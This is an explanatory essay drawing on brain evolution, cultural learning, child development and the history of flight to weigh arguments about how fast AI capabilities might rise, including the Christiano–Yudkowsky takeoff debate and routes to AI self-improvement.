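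The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about as many as expected in a primate brain of its size and around ten times as many as in a rodent brain that large. Herculano-Houzel concludes that its composition is ordinary for a primate and that only its very large number of neurons is remarkable. People who expect AI to improve mainly through larger models and more computing see this as evidence that evolution also worked by scaling up. The finding fits their view but doesn't show that size was enough. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Cell counts also leave out how the neurons connect, and small changes in wiring could have mattered as much as numbers.

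The same research bears on whether human ability is near some general limit. An adult's brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* attributes this to the number of neurons, each of which uses about the same amount of energy, and argues that energy limits this number rather than brain size. The brain's share is largest early in life. According to *From fossils to mind* (2023), a child's brain uses more than 60 per cent of the body's resting energy when most connections form.

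Birth may also limit brain size, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. Under the maternal energy hypothesis, brain size instead depends on how much energy a mother can supply while her child is developing. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the evidence for this hypothesis as good in humans and large-brained apes.

These limits look more like trade-offs than absolute barriers. *Evolution of the human brain* argues that blood supply and cooling probably don't cap brain size, because the heart and blood vessels could have evolved to support a larger brain. Researchers also disagree about why the human brain grew. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes the popular theory that cooked food provided the energy. The research suggests that human brains stopped at their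 present size because of the demands a larger brain would have placed on the body, and none of it points to a level of intelligence that brains could not exceed.

Machines do not share those particular limits. A brain runs on about 15 watts, while developers are building data centres that draw a gigawatt, as much power as about 67 million brains. So energy does not make human level a natural stopping point for AI, although a machine may need far more energy than a brain to do the same work.

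One constraint on brains may also apply to AI. In primates with a larger cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, a smaller share of its neurons send fibres to distant parts. The number that do grows as the total to the power of 0.841, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many long-distance fibres. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues warn that as AI models grow, moving data between chips can take more time than calculating. Both cases suggest that gains from size shrink as connections become the bottleneck, but neither suggests that this happens at human level.

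### The jump from ape to human

The human and chimpanzee lines separated a few million years ago, and humans then became far more capable much faster than anything in earlier evolution. People who expect sudden jumps in AI cite this as a precedent. They argue that if a modest change to an ape's brain led to a species that builds nuclear power plants, a modest change to an AI system might take it past human-level performance with almost no time spent at that level.

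Christiano replies in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution was not selecting for anything like general usefulness. Making tools, doing science and passing on knowledge matter very little to a chimpanzee's survival, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for a long time. Once such skills began to matter, progress was rapid. But AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful and will pick up simple improvements as they go. A measure that someone is trying to improve tends to rise smoothly, while others may jump.

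In a comment under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a reader named Rohin illustrates this with a physics student who needs abstract algebra and, after years of related mathematics, learns it very fast. The student's ability in abstract algebra leaps suddenly because the student wasn't trying to learn it before, but their ability in physics shows no such leap.

In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that selection for chipping flint axes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could also master metallurgy and nuclear physics, with no further change to the brain. Evolution can add only a few genes at a time, so he concludes that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must have brought many subjects within reach at once. He takes this to be a fact about how intelligence works, whatever evolution was selecting for. He also says that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent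 of the human "brain tech" but not 10 per cent of the human effect on the world, and that no ape drives a car even at ten times the human accident rate.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* reaches a similar but weaker conclusion. Evolution moves in small steps, without foresight. If ability rose steeply anyway, the route probably includes sudden jumps, and a developer who always looks for the steepest improvement is more likely to find one than a developer who wanders. Developers also optimise stand-ins for intelligence, such as predicting the next token, rather than intelligence itself, so a skill that nobody is measuring could still jump.

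In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, as Christiano's account requires. He gives only a 30 per cent chance that developers will keep finding all the simple, powerful improvements to AI, because whole fields sometimes overlook a good idea for years. For example, researchers neglected neural networks after an influential book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them. An idea that arrives late, when much more computing power is available, may produce a bigger jump than it would have earlier.

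Christiano's reply shows that the rise of humans doesn't imply a jump in AI, though it doesn't rule one out. The record since 2021 favours him so far. Models have become useful while still worse than people at many things, and their scores on the index of freelance projects rose over 13 months rather than all at once.

### Ability that people inherit from each other

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains what changed in another way. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people owe their abilities less to individual brainpower than to culture, the tools and know-how that each generation copies and improves. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860 and 1861. Its members ate nardoo, a plant that local people lived on, but didn't prepare it properly and starved despite eating their fill. They had normal brains but lacked the knowledge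 that local people had built up over generations.

Experiments with apes support him. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of puzzles to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on puzzles about space, quantity and cause, but far better on social tasks, especially learning a solution by watching someone else.

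Small improvements in copying can have large effects. If each person passes a skill on correctly with probability *p*, and the skill disappears at the first failure, then

average length of the chain = 1 / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 90 per cent, a skill passes through ten people on average before it is lost. At 95 per cent it passes through 20, and at 99 per cent through 100. Ngo uses a similar example to suggest that culture might become useful quite suddenly once a species copies well enough. A reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might still grow gradually. In a 2015 reply to a reader, Grace suggested a relevant test: if a trait is useless below some threshold, as wings too small to fly with are, most species should have either none of it or a lot. Intelligence in general seems to vary along a spectrum, but cumulative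 culture fits the threshold pattern better, since only humans have much of it.

If Henrich is right, Yudkowsky's line from mouse to Einstein mixes differences in brains with differences in accumulated culture. Einstein's place on it depends on Newton's and Maxwell's work as well as on his own brain, and a person raised without any culture might be close to the chimpanzee. An AI trained on human text starts with that culture. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* concludes that AI will not repeat the human jump. Pope argues that humans leapt ahead because evolution had no good way to pass knowledge between generations, and culture supplied one. AI training never had that bottleneck, so AI has no similar jump to gain from removing it.

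Pope's argument about this cause of the human jump is persuasive, but AI might have its own bottlenecks. For instance, a model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so most of what it works out for one user is lost. A method that let models keep these lessons might bring rapid gains, but developers are already working on the problem, so a surprise is less likely.

### Squirrels, cats and ghosts

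Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun use animals to argue that the important waypoint lies well below human level. According to *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a summary of a 2025 interview, Sutton thinks understanding a squirrel would take researchers "almost all the way" to human-level AI. LeCun said in 2024 that AI was not yet as clever as a house cat, which understands the physical world, has lasting memory and can plan.

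Evolutionary time offers some support for both. Vertebrates are more than 500 million years old, and the human and chimpanzee lines separated roughly 6 or 7 million years ago. If time measures difficulty, nearly 99 per cent of the work went into abilities that people share with other apes, and most of it into those they share with other mammals such as squirrels. Just over 1 per cent went into what came later, including language, mathematics and science.

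Time may be a poor measure of difficulty, however. Christiano's argument implies that being cleverer brought little advantage for most of that period, so evolution may not have been selecting for intelligence. AI has also gained abilities in nearly the reverse of the order in which they evolved. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and the Lean community certified the proof within a day, Mint reported. Robots still play football far worse than people. Squirrel-level competence was therefore not a necessary waypoint for mathematics. It might still be one for a machine that can do everything a person can, because people can climb trees and find hidden food.

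Sutton's claim is mainly about how AI should learn. Like Silver, who compared human text to fossil fuel, he wants it to learn from its own experience. He holds that animals never learn from examples of correct behaviour, but instead try things and see what follows, as infants do. In *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that language models have good models of the world. Sutton disagreed. In his view, they only mimic people, who do have such models.

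Patel replied with Henrich's work on how people learn complicated skills such as hunting largely by imitation. Sutton regards imitation as a thin layer on top of trial and error. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* observes that the two were talking about different things for much of the interview, because Patel had scientists and engineers in mind and Sutton had infants. In a later transcript from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel narrows the gap between the two kinds of learning by describing imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts one token. Models can also use what they learned by imitation as a starting point for learning from results. The mathematics models of 2025 and 2026 did this, which is strong evidence for Patel's side on subjects where a machine can check the answer. Patel still expects that if language models reach AGI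 first, the systems they build will follow Sutton's vision.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the interview in an October 2025 post called *Animals vs Ghosts*. He points out that a zebra can run soon after birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. It inherits most of what it needs from evolution, and Karpathy regards pretraining on text as a crude substitute for that inheritance. He considers the resulting language models a different kind of thing from animals. He calls them ghosts, imperfect copies distilled from what people have written, and suggests that they may relate to animals as aeroplanes do to birds.

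Karpathy thinks developers could make language models, which he calls ghosts, more like animals over time, or that the two might move further apart. If they are as different as he believes, we can't infer much from squirrels or cats about what a ghost will learn next. The metaphor also gives a reason to expect uneven abilities, since written text covers law and physics in great detail but hardly describes how to pick up an egg. But it does not show that ghosts must stop at the level of the people whose writing they learned from. Reinforcement learning can take them further, as it did in mathematics.

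### Children as a model for learning machines

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that researchers build a machine with a mind like a child's and then educate it, instead of imitating an adult's mind. Under this plan, the machine would reach child level before adult level.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that today's AI lacks a kind of learning that children have. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), written with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she distinguishes passing on what others know from finding out what is true. She groups language models with writing, printing and libraries as technologies for passing on knowledge. Small children are also good imitators, but they spend much of their time exploring, which lets them discover things that nobody has told them.

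In one of the team's tests, participants had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base they could trace. Children aged three to seven and adults usually chose the teapot, while most of the language models chose it less often. Other research uses a machine that lights up when someone puts certain blocks on it. Children can work out the rule by trying combinations, whereas language models did poorly at inferring it even from good evidence.

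Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The distinction matters more than the scores, but reinforcement learning has weakened it. The small model that learned an invented programming language found methods that nobody had shown it, and the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture contradicted what experts believed. In both cases, a checker could test whether an attempt worked. Children explore without one and choose what to investigate. Current agents are still weak at that, as the dull physics problems they propose suggest.

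Children can also outperform adults on some tasks. In a 2014 study by Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues, the machine sometimes lit up only when blocks were combined. Four- and five-year-olds accepted this unusual rule more quickly than adults did, because adults assumed that each block worked or failed alone. This suggests that even human development doesn't pass through a single series of levels. Machines need not learn in the human order either. AlphaZero learned early on what chess pieces are worth, as pupils do, but AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, a basic tactic in Go, much later than human beginners do.

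LeCun draws on children for an argument about data. He calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the two optic nerves together carry about 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

By his estimate, this is about 50 times as much as the text that trained the largest language models of the time, so he doubts that text alone can lead to human-level intelligence. The calculation shows that children receive a great deal of information that text leaves out, but it is weak evidence that they need it. Much visual input repeats what the eye received a moment earlier, and children born blind grow up to be as intelligent as others with a tiny fraction of that data.

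### Birds and aeroplanes

Engineers built flying machines without copying feathers or flapping wings, so flight is a precedent for building intelligence without copying the brain. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses it to answer people who think human-level AI must be far off because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. In 1900 somebody could have made the same case against flight, since birds were complex, poorly understood and energy-efficient. The Wright brothers flew three years later, soon after engines became powerful enough for their weight.

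Kokotajlo explains that much of a bird's complexity has nothing to do with flying. A bird has to grow from an egg, repair itself and live on seeds or insects, and engineers could ignore those requirements. Brains have to meet similar demands. He suggests that network size and the amount of computing used in training may be AI's equivalent of engine power, and that researchers with enough of both may not need to understand the brain. He argues that the brain's complexity and mystery are poor reasons for thinking human-level AI is distant, but he does not claim to prove that it is near.

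In the history of flight, engine power was necessary but not sufficient, and the same may be true of computing power in AI. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine that produced about 52 horsepower and weighed roughly 95 kilograms. The Wrights' engine produced 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms. Langley had nearly four times as much power for each kilogram, yet his aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice that autumn. The Wrights had worked out how to control an aircraft in the air and had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

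Yudkowsky uses the Wright brothers to argue about the speed of AI progress, disputing Christiano's claim that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. He says the Wrights built prototypes, but not ones that "flew but 80% slower". He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which was a pile that didn't quite work an hour before it started.

That is true of the moment of take-off, but progress afterwards was gradual. The Wrights' first powered flight, after three years of flying gliders, lasted 12 seconds and covered 37 metres. It took them until October 1905 to cover 39 kilometres in a single flight. Flight therefore had a threshold, but it was far below what birds can do.

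Aeroplanes passed birds gradually, on some measures but not others. By 1911 they were faster in level flight than the common swift, one of the fastest birds, which reaches about 110 kilometres an hour. The young bar-tailed godwit that flew from Alaska to Tasmania in 2022 covered 13,560 kilometres without stopping, a distance aeroplanes first beat in 1946, when an American navy crew flew about 18,000. But no aeroplane can land on a twig or gather its own fuel on the way. This is a fair precedent for AI's uneven abilities, but a much weaker guide to the timing of AI progress, because engine power and computing power grew at different rates.

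### Genes, culture and cooperation in AI

Genewein and colleagues use evolution to sort the ways AI might improve itself, matching three forms of self-improvement to three processes that made humans more capable.

| Process in humans | Counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic evolution | Better code, network designs and chips | AI systems can change theirs quickly and precisely |
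| Cultural evolution | Reusable outputs such as proofs, software and training data | Developers can train the next model on them directly |
| Cooperation and division of labour | Groups of specialised agents | Specialisation in today's groups is often superficial |

Genes change slowly, so culture and cooperation produced most of the recent gains in what people can do. Even with every earlier physics text, Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food. Changes to an AI's design, the equivalent of genetic change, may matter much more than genetic change did for humans, because rewriting a program takes far less time than producing a new human generation. AlphaZero improved only through the equivalent of culture, by learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed.

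The mapping is useful for listing routes, but it doesn't show that any of them will be fast. Human evolution had no goal, and natural selection always had a reliable test, which was whether an organism left descendants. Developers choose what to improve and have to measure whether they have succeeded, but they have no equally reliable score for general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement might stall or go wrong if evaluation can't keep up with it.

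Physical work would also slow progress, because AI researchers would have to wait for experiments and for factories to make new chips. Progress also tends to take more effort as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training those additional people took decades. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months, or somewhat later if part of that growth came from extra spending. So if AI researchers become as good as human ones, the growing effort needed to find new ideas may slow progress less than it has slowed human science, except where researchers have to wait for physical work.
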